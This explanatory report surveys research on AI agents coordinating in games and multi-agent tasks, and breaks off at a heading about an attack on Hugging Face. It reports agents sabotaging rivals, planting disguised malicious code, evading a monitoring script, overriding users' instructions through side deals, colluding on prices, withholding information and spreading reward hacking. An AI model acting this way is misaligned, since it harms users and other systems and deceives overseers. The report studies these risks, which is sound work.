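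Agents that only take hints literally miss some useful inferences. Researchers can therefore repeat the training, so that agents at each new level interpret past actions as if agents from the level before had taken them. A level-2 agent that sees its partner avoid an apparently good move can infer that the partner knows a reason not to make it. Hu, Lerer and colleagues prove that each level has exactly one solution, so separate training runs should in principle produce the same agent. The proof requires players to take turns. If two drivers choose left or right simultaneously, off-belief learning can settle on either side, as self-play can.

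The table shows average scores from their experiments with two-player Hanabi. The last column gives scores when the partner is a bot that imitates recorded human play.

| Training method | With own partner | With separately trained agents | With the human-imitating bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play (SAD) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
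| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 4 scores almost as well with strangers that trained in the same way as it does with familiar partners, but it still loses about 7 points when paired with the imitation of a person, and other-play loses far more.

The unfamiliar partners in the middle column differ only mildly from the agents they play with, because the same program trained them with different random seeds. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, checked whether this makes the test too easy. They wrote 22 versions of other-play that differed in details of the code, and dropped 11 that played badly even with their own partners. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 together and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. The usual test therefore does not seem too easy for other-play,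 at least in this game. But all these agents were trained with other-play, so the comparison does not test how well they would play with people, who do not share their training method.

### Hanabi with people

Hu, Lerer and colleagues also tested other-play with 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent, in random order. To reduce the effect of luck, the researchers dealt each deck twice, to different people with different agents. Teams that made three mistakes kept their points. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They made three mistakes in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. When the agents were compared on the same deck, the other-play agent scored higher 15 times, tied twice and scored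 lower 3 times.

The self-play agent in this test had done well with unfamiliar self-play agents whose training differed only in the random seed, averaging 20.99, but it still did badly with people.

Even skilled people find it hard to cooperate with strangers. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) compared two AI agents with experts who had played more than 500 hours of Hanabi. The agents and the experts each played with a range of people, under random usernames that hid who was who. Overall, both agents scored higher than the experts. The experts scored clearly higher than the agents when playing with other experts, although the number of games in each group was small.

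Tests with people are slow and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević and colleagues built bots to stand in for human players. They trained the bots on 101,096 two-player games from a Hanabi website, then improved them by reinforcement learning while keeping them close to human play. The bots predicted a person's next move correctly 63% of the time. With these bots as partners, off-belief learning averaged 21.04 points, other-play 13.91 and ordinary self-play 10.16. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, averaged 5.43, or 9.91 when its prompt explained the players' conventions. The bots averaged 22.76 with each other.

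### Cooking with people

In the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen. In the version that Carroll and colleagues built for research, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. Both cooks can see everything, so the difficulty lies in dividing the work and staying out of each other's way. Suppose a person playing with a machine goes to get a dish for a finished soup, although the machine could serve it faster. A machine that plans for a partner who plays perfectly will also go to get a dish, because such a partner would turn back for an onion.

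For each of five kitchens, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people and trained a network to imitate the players. They then trained an agent with this imitation as its partner and compared it with agents trained by self-play. When they tested both with a second imitation, based on other recordings, the self-play agents did far worse than they had with their own partners, and had trouble matching even a program that only copied human play. Training with the imitation also gave higher scores in most of the kitchens when real people played the other cook, though the advantage was smaller than with the second imitation.

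Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained an agent to work with people without recording any human play. In their method, fictitious co-play, researchers train a set of agents separately by self-play. They save copies of each agent at several stages of its training, so the collection includes clumsy partners as well as skilled ones. They then train a new agent to work with all of these fixed partners. When paired with people, this agent scored significantly higher than agents trained by self-play or with an imitation of people, and the participants strongly preferred it.

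Success in Overcooked may show less about coordination than it seems. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found that most failures with new partners in the original game happened because an agent ended up in situations it had rarely met in training, not because partners used conflicting codes. Their new version adds chance and private information, and in some kitchens partners have to work out a code while they play.

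If unfamiliar situations are the problem, training in many kitchens should help even without varied partners. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) reports that self-play across a wide range of kitchens helped agents cooperate with new partners, including people, in kitchens they had never seen.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained an agent while varying both its partners and its kitchens. The agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate its partner. In an online study, 73 people each played games of 200 time steps with this agent and five others, in random order. In the two test kitchens, the new agent scored significantly higher than the other five, and participants rated it more adaptable and less frustrating.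 The new agent had not trained in these kitchens, while four of the others had, so the result is good evidence that varied training carries over to people.

These gains in working with people are real, but the tasks are narrow. Everyone in the kitchen gets points for the same soups, and a confused partner can at worst waste time.

### Language models as partners

Language models start with much of the common knowledge that self-play agents lack. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on Hanabi, with each model choosing its moves from a text description. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people. The model teams kept their points after a third mistake, so their scores are higher than they would be under the stricter rule, in which a third mistake forfeits all points.

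The models were less sensitive to a change of partners than the self-play agents were. In one test, a team of o4-mini models averaged 11.3 and a team of Grok 3 Mini models averaged 14.9. When a single Grok 3 Mini joined a team of o4-minis, the score rose by about 1.7 points, to between the two averages. Mixing self-play agents, by contrast, usually produces a team far worse than either original team.

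Newer models do much better. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave each model up to two hours to write a program that plays a cooperative game. The model was told to make its program work well with independently written partners. It could run two copies of the program together and revise it, but had no access to the internet or to programs from other runs. The finished programs played without help from the models.

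The table shows their results averaged over the six OvercookedV2 kitchens. Scores can be negative. Strangers here are agents or programs from separate runs of the same method.

| Method | With own partner | With strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 171 | −17 |
| Other-play | 142 | 15 |
| Fictitious co-play | 58 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 181 | 159 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 178 | 156 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
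| Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

Programs written by models from different companies also worked well together, and the best pairing was GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1. In the hardest nine-card version of Yokai, these two models' programs averaged 6.5 and 6.9 with unfamiliar partners, while pairs of people had averaged 5.7 in 25 games.

Memorised solutions are unlikely to account for these results, although the models share a great deal of general knowledge from their training data. Both Claude models could name all six kitchens, but GPT-6 Astra could name none, and none of the four models could reproduce a layout exactly. The programs also did well in two kitchens that Chirra and colleagues designed themselves.

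This is the most direct evidence so far for claim 2, that the difficulties of teamwork shrink as AI becomes more capable. Better general-purpose models were enough for further progress, which researchers had expected to require new algorithms. Weaker models in the same tests scored lower with unfamiliar partners.

However, greater ability alone did not make the programs compatible. When Chirra and colleagues told the models to maximise the score with their own partner instead, the more capable models wrote programs with a larger gap between their scores with familiar partners and with strangers. More capable models are better at both inventing and avoiding private codes, so the outcome depends on what developers ask for.

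Specialised methods also remain useful in Hanabi. Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 19.5 with strangers of the same kind, well below off-belief learning's 23.8. Chirra and colleagues got the best results with a hybrid, a neural network trained by self-play with a penalty for departing from the moves that a model's program would make. The version based on GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 24.1 with strangers and 21.8 with the bots that Dizdarević and colleagues built.

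The same experiments cast doubt on bots as substitutes for people. Off-belief learning averaged 19.7 with those bots but only 5.2 with the Will-Hanabi bot, a program that Hanabi players wrote to follow their own conventions. Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 14.9 with the Will-Hanabi bot, and 20.3 once the model had read a description of the conventions. Both kinds of bot are meant to play like people, but a method can score well with one and badly with the other, so a good score with either is weak evidence of a good score with a person. Chirra and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in the real world.

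The ability to cooperate with strangers also carries risks. Ramesh and colleagues note that agents who better understand what others believe could use that understanding to manipulate them as well as to work with them. And if programs written by rival companies' models can coordinate without exchanging messages or training together, developing the models separately is weak protection against collusion.

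### A driving test with two sets of rules

Hammond and colleagues tested language models on a task in which two cars must make way for an emergency vehicle and a failure to coordinate could lead to deaths. In the researchers' set-up, American drivers yield to the right and Indian drivers to the left. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, on the American rule and another on the Indian rule, using examples that GPT-4 wrote and people checked. A version of GPT-4 that can process images described each scene to both models, which then chose their actions.

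The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations (5%) without the special training and in 31 of 40 (77.5%) with it. Such a large difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the simulations were independent, the 95% confidence intervals are about 1% to 17% without the training and 62% to 88% with it.

The test shows that two models can each follow a sensible rule, share a goal and still block an ambulance. Specialised training can cause this, since the original models rarely failed. But the researchers built the clash into the training, so the 77.5% doesn't estimate how often real cars would fail. The models are also several generations old. A current model might detect that its partner was pulling over to the wrong side and adapt, as some programs in OvercookedV2 do.

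As with the two self-driving taxis, though, the simplest remedy is to give the agents the information they lack. Written conventions helped Claude Fable 5.1 in Hanabi, and manufacturers can similarly give both cars the local rule. They have strong reasons to do so, which again supports claim 3.

### One payoff that only the person knows

In all these games, both partners know what counts as success, but a machine that helps people usually has to work out what they want. An assistance game models this as a common-payoff game between a person and a machine. Both receive R(s, a, b, θ), where s is the state, a and b are the actions of the person and the machine, and θ is the person's goal. Only the person knows θ, so the machine starts with a probability for each possible goal.

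Suppose a person wants either tomato soup or onion soup, and the machine assigns equal probability to each. The table shows the payoff that the person and the machine share.

| Machine's action | Person wants tomato soup | Person wants onion soup | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch tomatoes | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Fetch onions | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| Stand aside | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the machine has to act at once, it should stand aside, which gives a payoff of 2. But suppose people always begin by picking up the ingredient they want, and the machine can watch the person's first move. If the person picks up a tomato, the machine can infer the goal and fetch more tomatoes, which gives a payoff of 10.

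People are not always so consistent. If they pick up the ingredient they want 90% of the time, seeing someone pick up a tomato raises the probability of tomato soup from 50% to 90%. Fetching tomatoes is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 on average, still better than standing aside. In general, if the probability of tomato soup is p, fetching tomatoes is worth 20p − 10, which is more than the 2 from standing aside only when p is above 0.6. Below that, the machine does better to stand aside or look for more evidence.

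The main argument that common-payoff theory matters for alignment concerns a machine that is uncertain about the goal, instead of starting with a fixed one that might be wrong. Because it also shares the person's payoff, it gains by observing people, asking them and accepting correction. The person also has a reason to make the goal clear, for example by walking a little further to pick up a tomato when the onions are closer.

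Research on teams then applies directly, because an assistance game is a Dec-POMDP with two agents, one of which has private information about the goal. The game also has several equilibria. The person could pick up an onion to signal that they want tomato soup, and this would work as well as picking up a tomato if the machine expected it. A machine that learned such a code in self-play would misinterpret real people, so zero-shot coordination is part of the alignment problem in this model.

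Most earlier work on assistance games considered only a few possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) tests a much larger problem in the building game Minecraft. A simulated person, which is a network trained to imitate people, builds a structure from a plan. The assistant can't see the plan and has to infer it from what the person builds, out of about 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. On structures that did not appear in training, the new method produced a more effective assistant than a carefully tuned version of PPO. The assistant itself completed 27% of the goal on average, and the simulated person took 158 actions.

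The experiment shows that a machine can help with a goal nobody has told it, even when the number of possible goals is enormous. But every goal was a structure made of blocks, and the simulator could measure exactly how closely the building matched the plan. Nobody can similarly calculate how well a machine has served a person's wishes in general.

### If the machine misreads the person

An assistance game depends on an accurate model of how people act on their goals. If the person in the soup example picks up whichever ingredient is closer, the first move is no evidence of which soup they want, and the chance of tomato soup stays at 50%. A machine that still assumes people pick the ingredient they want 90% of the time will fetch tomatoes and expect a payoff of 8. Its true average payoff will be 0, less than the 2 it would get by standing aside.

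*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a similar failure in Overcooked. In one kitchen, onion soup was more efficient to make, so agents trained by fictitious co-play had only met partners that made it. When a person chose to make tomato soup, these agents disrupted that plan. Training with varied partners doesn't help if none of them shares the preferences of the person the agent later works with.

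How much harm a wrong model of people does depends on how the machine uses it. In Carroll and colleagues' experiments, the model that imitated human cooks predicted real participants poorly, but training with it still produced better partners. A planning program that relied fully on an inaccurate model sometimes got stuck and did much worse than one that ignored human habits. A more capable machine would probably build a better model of people, but if it also relied on that model more, the remaining errors could do more damage.

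The theory also assumes that the machine's payoff is the same as the person's. An assistance game describes how a machine that shares the person's payoff should behave when it is unsure exactly what that payoff is. It does not guarantee that training will produce such a machine.

### More than one person

With one person and one machine, a shared payoff is a reasonable description of what alignment should achieve. But if two people share a kitchen with only one pot, and one wants tomato soup while the other wants onion, they have to bargain over what the shared payoff should be, even if the machine knows both preferences perfectly. If the machine favours the stronger preference, each person gains by exaggerating and no longer has an incentive to be clear about their goals.

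Giving each person a separate machine doesn't solve this either. As in the delegation games that Sourbut and colleagues studied, both machines could be perfect assistants and still get in each other's way at the pot. For this reason, funders of cooperation research treat aligning one machine with one person as a separate field. Assistance games answer part of claim 1, because removing the conflict between a person and a machine is itself a safety goal. They don't answer claim 4, because the conflicts behind the most serious multi-agent dangers are between the people or organisations that the machines serve.

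## Experiments comparing agents with the same goal and agents with different goals

Hammond and colleagues predict that greater ability will reduce miscoordination but may worsen conflict and collusion, where the agents' objectives are in tension with the outcome people want. This prediction is relevant to claim 2, about ability, and claim 4, about conflicting interests.

The claim that miscoordination declines as agents become more capable would be wrong if more capable agents with a shared goal repeatedly worked together no better than weaker ones. The claim that conflict and collusion may get worse is harder to refute because it only describes a possibility, but steady improvement across many mixed-motive tasks would be strong evidence against it. The cleanest test would run several generations of models on the same task, first with a shared reward and then with separate rewards, and change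 nothing else. Research on language models has mostly studied the two conditions in different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the differences in results.

### Claude agents with a shared project

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports experiments on several versions of its Claude model, some with agents that shared a goal and some with agents that had different goals. In one shared task, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. They had identical prompts and a forum for coordination, and they reviewed each other's findings. A team of Claude Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws, while Mythos Preview agents that worked independently found 21. But the team used 27 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), while the independent agents used 6.5 million, and about half of the team's finds were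 outside the directories that the independent agents searched. Within those directories, both approaches found about the same number of flaws per token.

A team of Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 flaws. This low count probably reflects the agents' skill at finding flaws more than their teamwork, because an agent that missed a flaw didn't delay the others.

In a task that made agents depend on each other, Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to write a text-based fantasy game in a shared code repository. It tried five models and three prompts, one of which made a single agent chief executive. The prompts made little difference, and all the games were bad. The models did differ in how they handled pull requests, which are proposed changes to the shared code. In teams of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but few were merged into the game, often because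 they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five, merged most of its changes while also working on files that other agents had written.

Another test gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 discussions. Groups of the other models did so in 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. In theory, teammates who can talk freely do best to report everything they know. Groups of the weaker models could do this but often chose wrongly, either because agents kept decisive facts to themselves or because the others gave those facts too little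 weight.

These results fit the prediction that miscoordination fades, except that copies of a model tend to make the same choice at the same time, as the two self-driving taxis did. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents that shared a job queue sent it 2.4 million requests in one run, and the system accepted 117.

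### Claude agents with incompatible goals

Anthropic also gave three copies of the same model conflicting instructions. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours and ran the test 120 times with each model.

Agents running on every model soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its program identify itself as a rival's so that the rival's monitoring script would leave it alone.

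In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out, or the agents never settled it. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In many of the successful runs, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a person to intervene.

The contrast with the game experiment supports claim 4. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 wasted each other's work when they shared a goal and attacked each other when their goals were incompatible. But the newest model ended its conflicts far more often than the older ones, the opposite of what would happen if conflict got worse with ability. Anthropic adds that Mythos-class agents often locked the others out before making peace, and that more capable models can take forceful action faster. A later truce would not help if the first attack had done permanent damage.

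Some truces were also a problem because agents abandoned their users' instructions under a deal they had negotiated among themselves. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest between the programming languages and let the winner keep the program. The agent using Rust looked for criteria that seemed neutral but favoured Rust, and the losers accepted the result.

Anthropic also observed collusion among three to eight agents that sold goods with the same wholesale cost, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they matched prices to the penny by reading a public list. Anthropic didn't compare model generations on this task, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether collusion grows with ability.

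### Coordination across a wider range of models

Studies of other developers' models give less support to the idea that ability improves coordination. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Coordination rates ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85, while cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's skill at coordinating is therefore a poor guide to whether it will cooperate when it could gain by defecting, which supports treating the two as separate problems. The narrow range of coordination rates also gives no sign that coordination improves much with ability, at least in simple games.

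*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested whether copies of one model can coordinate in a single round without communicating. In most two-player games, several models did better than the equilibrium baseline, especially when they had to make matching choices. Open-weight models did worse than the baseline when they had to make different choices. In team games with three actions, most models did worse than the baseline, and larger models were no more likely to succeed.

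*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against the prediction. Ten copies of a model complete tasks that each require four pieces of information, most of which other agents hold. An agent can ask for a piece, and the holder can send a copy at no cost. All the agents are instructed to maximise the system's total revenue. A simple program that always asks, answers and submits without delay completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

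To find out why models fell short, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. The system either sent all the requests, leaving the agents to answer them and submit finished tasks, or answered all the requests, so that the agents only had to ask and submit. The table gives results for six of the eight models, as a percentage of the simple program's score.

| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Answers automated |
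|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 did much worse than o3-mini, a weaker model. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 was withholding information, because it did well once the system answered requests on its behalf. They conclude the same about o3-mini, but this is less convincing because o3-mini answered 95% of requests in normal play, and its score fell sharply only when the system sent the requests. The large number of automatic requests may have changed its behaviour.

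Across the eight models, the correlation between general ability and score was 0.16. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so these results don't rule out that ability helps. All eight models also date from 2025 or earlier. In the more recent OvercookedV2 tests, stronger models wrote programs that worked better with strangers.

QMIX uses the shared reward to train every StarCraft agent's network, whereas the language models in this study were given a shared goal only as a sentence in a prompt. The environment credited each agent with the tasks it completed itself, so an agent trying to raise its own total had no reason to help. A small bonus for sharing improved the results of models that withheld information. Explicit instructions on when to ask, send and submit roughly doubled the scores of models that had trouble carrying out the task.

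### Reasoning models and public goods

In a public-goods game, each player decides how much to contribute to a common fund that benefits everyone. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven agents 20 tokens each per round for 15 rounds. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among the members of a group. If all seven agents are in one group, a contributed token returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to the contributor. Each agent therefore does better by keeping its tokens, but each ends up with 32 if everyone contributes everything and 20 if nobody contributes. The agents could also choose a group in which members could pay to reward or punish each other.

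The table compares ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Free riders are agents that contributed five tokens or fewer.

| Model | Type | Average contribution | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ordinary | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% |
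| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |

People contributed 18.3 tokens on average in the experiment the researchers based the game on. The reasoning models contributed less than the ordinary ones, but o3-mini's average contribution rose with its reasoning effort. Both patterns are uncertain because the researchers ran o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini only once each, and the others five times.

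*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) better isolates the effect of reasoning because it uses the same model in every condition. GPT-4o played a single round of a public-goods game in groups of four, with 100 trials per condition. It cooperated much less often when the prompt made it reason step by step or when it reconsidered its first decision.

Other results suggest the opposite. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), models played the prisoner's dilemma without explicit reasoning, and the length of their record of past rounds varied. The cooperation rate of GPT-OSS-20B fell from 87% with no record to 25% with a record of 80 rounds. The larger GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 94% of the time with no record and 100% with a record of any length.

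Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8.3% in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70% of the time and its small ones about 40%. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation, so training choices probably matter more than ability alone.

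A model's average cooperation rate can also hide how it behaves once its partner can no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 56% of rounds overall but never in the tenth and final round, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in that round. If more capable models learn to cooperate only while it benefits them, a rising average would be falsely reassuring.

### When a lake collapses through bad planning

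Some failures in social dilemmas come from poor reasoning. GovSim, the benchmark in which language models often exhausted a shared resource, shows how this can happen. As *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes the rules, a lake starts with up to 100 units of fish. After each round's catch, the remaining stock doubles, up to a limit of 100, and it collapses if it falls below 5. If five agents each take 10 units from a full lake, the remaining 50 double to 100, and the group can repeat this for all 12 rounds, catching 600 units in total. If each takes 15, the remaining 25 double to only 50, and the next catch empties the lake, for a total of 125.

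The greedy agents end up with 25 units each instead of 120, so even a selfish agent that planned ahead would want the group to take less. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most failures in GovSim to models' inability to reason about the long-term consequences of what they take. More capable models should fail in this way less often, even though the game is mixed-motive.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents fishing in a lake could write their own rules, penalise large catches, redistribute resources and expel members. When fish were plentiful, these powers raised the rate at which the whole group survived by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when the lake could not feed everyone, although extended reasoning partly helped.

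The social-dilemma results show no steady trend in cooperation as agents become more capable. They count against assuming that cooperation will improve automatically, but they don't establish that it will get worse.

### Groups within a team

The division between shared and differing goals is less clear when some members of a team pursue a goal of their own. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) looked for such groups in tasks with one joint score, such as dividing up software work, scheduling meetings or moving patients through hospitals. The researchers opened a private channel between two randomly chosen agents without hinting that they should collude.

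The researchers measured collusion in messages and in actions. A language model rated the messages from 0 to 5. For actions, they calculated how far each agent fell short of the best result it could have obtained on its own, given what the others did. The pair had an advantage if its members fell short by less than the rest of the team did.

Across 19 models, the private channel raised the message rating by 0.51 on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.71. The pair's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval of −0.52 to 1.19 includes zero. Nakamura and colleagues count a model as colluding in its actions if the advantage increased at all, as it did for 11 of the 19. If the channel had no effect, about half the models would show an increase by chance. A follow-up with 50 paired runs found a significant increase for GPT-4.1-mini, but the researchers had picked that model because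 of its high result in the first test.

Even the message ratings are open to question. In one example of supposed collusion, an agent claims a task that suits it, suggests others for its partner and proposes that they avoid duplicates, all of which a good teammate might also write. The experiment also can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel.

When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own reward, the advantage rose in 15 of 19 models. That instruction gave the pair a different goal, so the game no longer had a common payoff. Claim 1, that a shared payoff removes conflict by assumption, is still mathematically true. But writing a joint score into a prompt doesn't guarantee that every agent pursues it, because another instruction or earlier training may have given some of them a different goal.

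In the test without instructions to collude, larger models colluded less in their actions, contrary to the prediction, but this is weak evidence because the average effect was so uncertain. In the hospital task, groups achieved their aims more reliably if they included the agent that controlled supplies. When a second model monitored the private messages and reported suspicious ones to the whole team, the advantage of pairs told to collude fell from 3.8 to 0.4.

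### Cheating that spreads between teammates

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, describes a failure that can occur without conflicting interests or an agreement to collude. The failure is reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions prohibited writing code to fit particular tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete as specified.

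When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, agents could read their teammates' previous submissions, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in this record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Both groups ran the same model with the same weights, so further training did not cause the difference.

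Part of the effect came from the prompt. A third of team agents cheated in the first round, before they had anything to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the prompt saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone also cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record did.

Seeing a cheat also led some agents to cheat, even when a reviewer had rejected it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record had no labels, and 82% did when it showed the cheat as accepted.

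The effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The effect also varied between problems. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, cheating on one problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

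These agents had nothing to gain at each other's expense, so the spread of cheating is not conflict. It fits better among the risk factors that Hammond and colleagues list separately, such as network effects, in which a small change in one part of a group alters the behaviour of the whole. Claim 4, that the worst dangers come from differing interests, may still be right, but eliminating those differences would not stop bad behaviour from spreading. Claim 3, that companies will solve team problems anyway, also looks weaker here, because a company that tracked only the share of accepted work would see cheating as an improvement.

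### Prompts, toy games and agreeable models

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that simple games with current language models can't provide robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave in the real world. Models respond strongly to wording that has nothing to do with the incentives. Their training data probably also contains many examples of the prisoner's dilemma, so they may repeat a familiar answer that they would not apply to a less recognisable conflict.

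Prompts can also determine what an agent is trying to achieve. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately told their agents nothing about the aim of the public-goods game. One o1-mini agent explained that giving nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff", an aim it had supplied itself. A low contribution could therefore reflect a different reading of the task as well as a selfish disposition. Anthropic, by contrast, gave its three programmers explicit instructions that could not all be carried out.

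Developers train most models to be helpful and harmless, which may make them cooperate for reasons unrelated to the game. In *The Memory Curse*, five of the six models cooperated at least 93% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, however long the record was. The foundation warns that such cooperation may reflect a lack of strategic skill, and that agents trained for other purposes may behave differently. It also notes that models can change their behaviour when they recognise a test.

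Comparisons between generations are also hard to interpret because a new model usually differs from its predecessor in both ability and training. Mythos 5's truces may result as much from Anthropic's safety training as from intelligence. Researchers could distinguish these effects by training models of different ability in the same way, then testing them under shared and separate rewards.

The foundation recommends measuring individual properties, such as whether an agent keeps promises even when doing so is against its interests, across many different tasks. Researchers could then predict how a group of agents with known properties will behave and test the prediction in a simulated conflict.

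## What deployed and internally run systems have shown

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, most current multi-agent deployments serve a single principal. This makes them the closest real-world equivalent of a common-payoff game. The known failures of such teams are mostly mundane. In July 2026, however, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began to cooperate and attacked an outside company.

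### Teams that work for one organisation

For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups about their use of AI agents. Most organisations had several agents but rarely connected them deliberately. Coding was the main exception, because commercial coding agents use subagents. Some customer-service systems also contain several agents, but often only one is active at a time. A router passes the customer's whole query to a specialist agent, which leaves little room for misunderstanding.

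Evidence of what goes wrong in such teams comes mainly from studies rather than accident records. In one study that Reid and colleagues cite, about a third of failures were due to miscoordination. Agents withheld information, drifted away from the task, failed to ask for clarification or acted against their own stated reasoning. Reid and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented example in which a chatbot tells a booking agent in plain words that an employee needs a flight to Sydney. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had been required to fill in a form, the empty fields for airport and cabin class would have prompted a question.

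Errors also pass from one agent to the next. In a team of a planner, an executor and a critic, a flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected few earlier mistakes. Adding agents as checkers helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes. A comparison of over 350 language models found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On questions with four options, two wrong answers would match by chance a third of the time.

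These failures fit claim 3, that companies have commercial reasons to solve the problems of teams of agents, because the company pays for the wrong ticket. The remedies are ordinary engineering, such as structured forms, a final check against the original request and a mixture of models. The evidence is less clear on claim 2, that the difficulties shrink as agents become more capable. GitHub's engineers attribute such failures to "missing structure, not model capability", although a more capable booking agent might ask which airport the traveller was using.

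### The attack on Hugging Face

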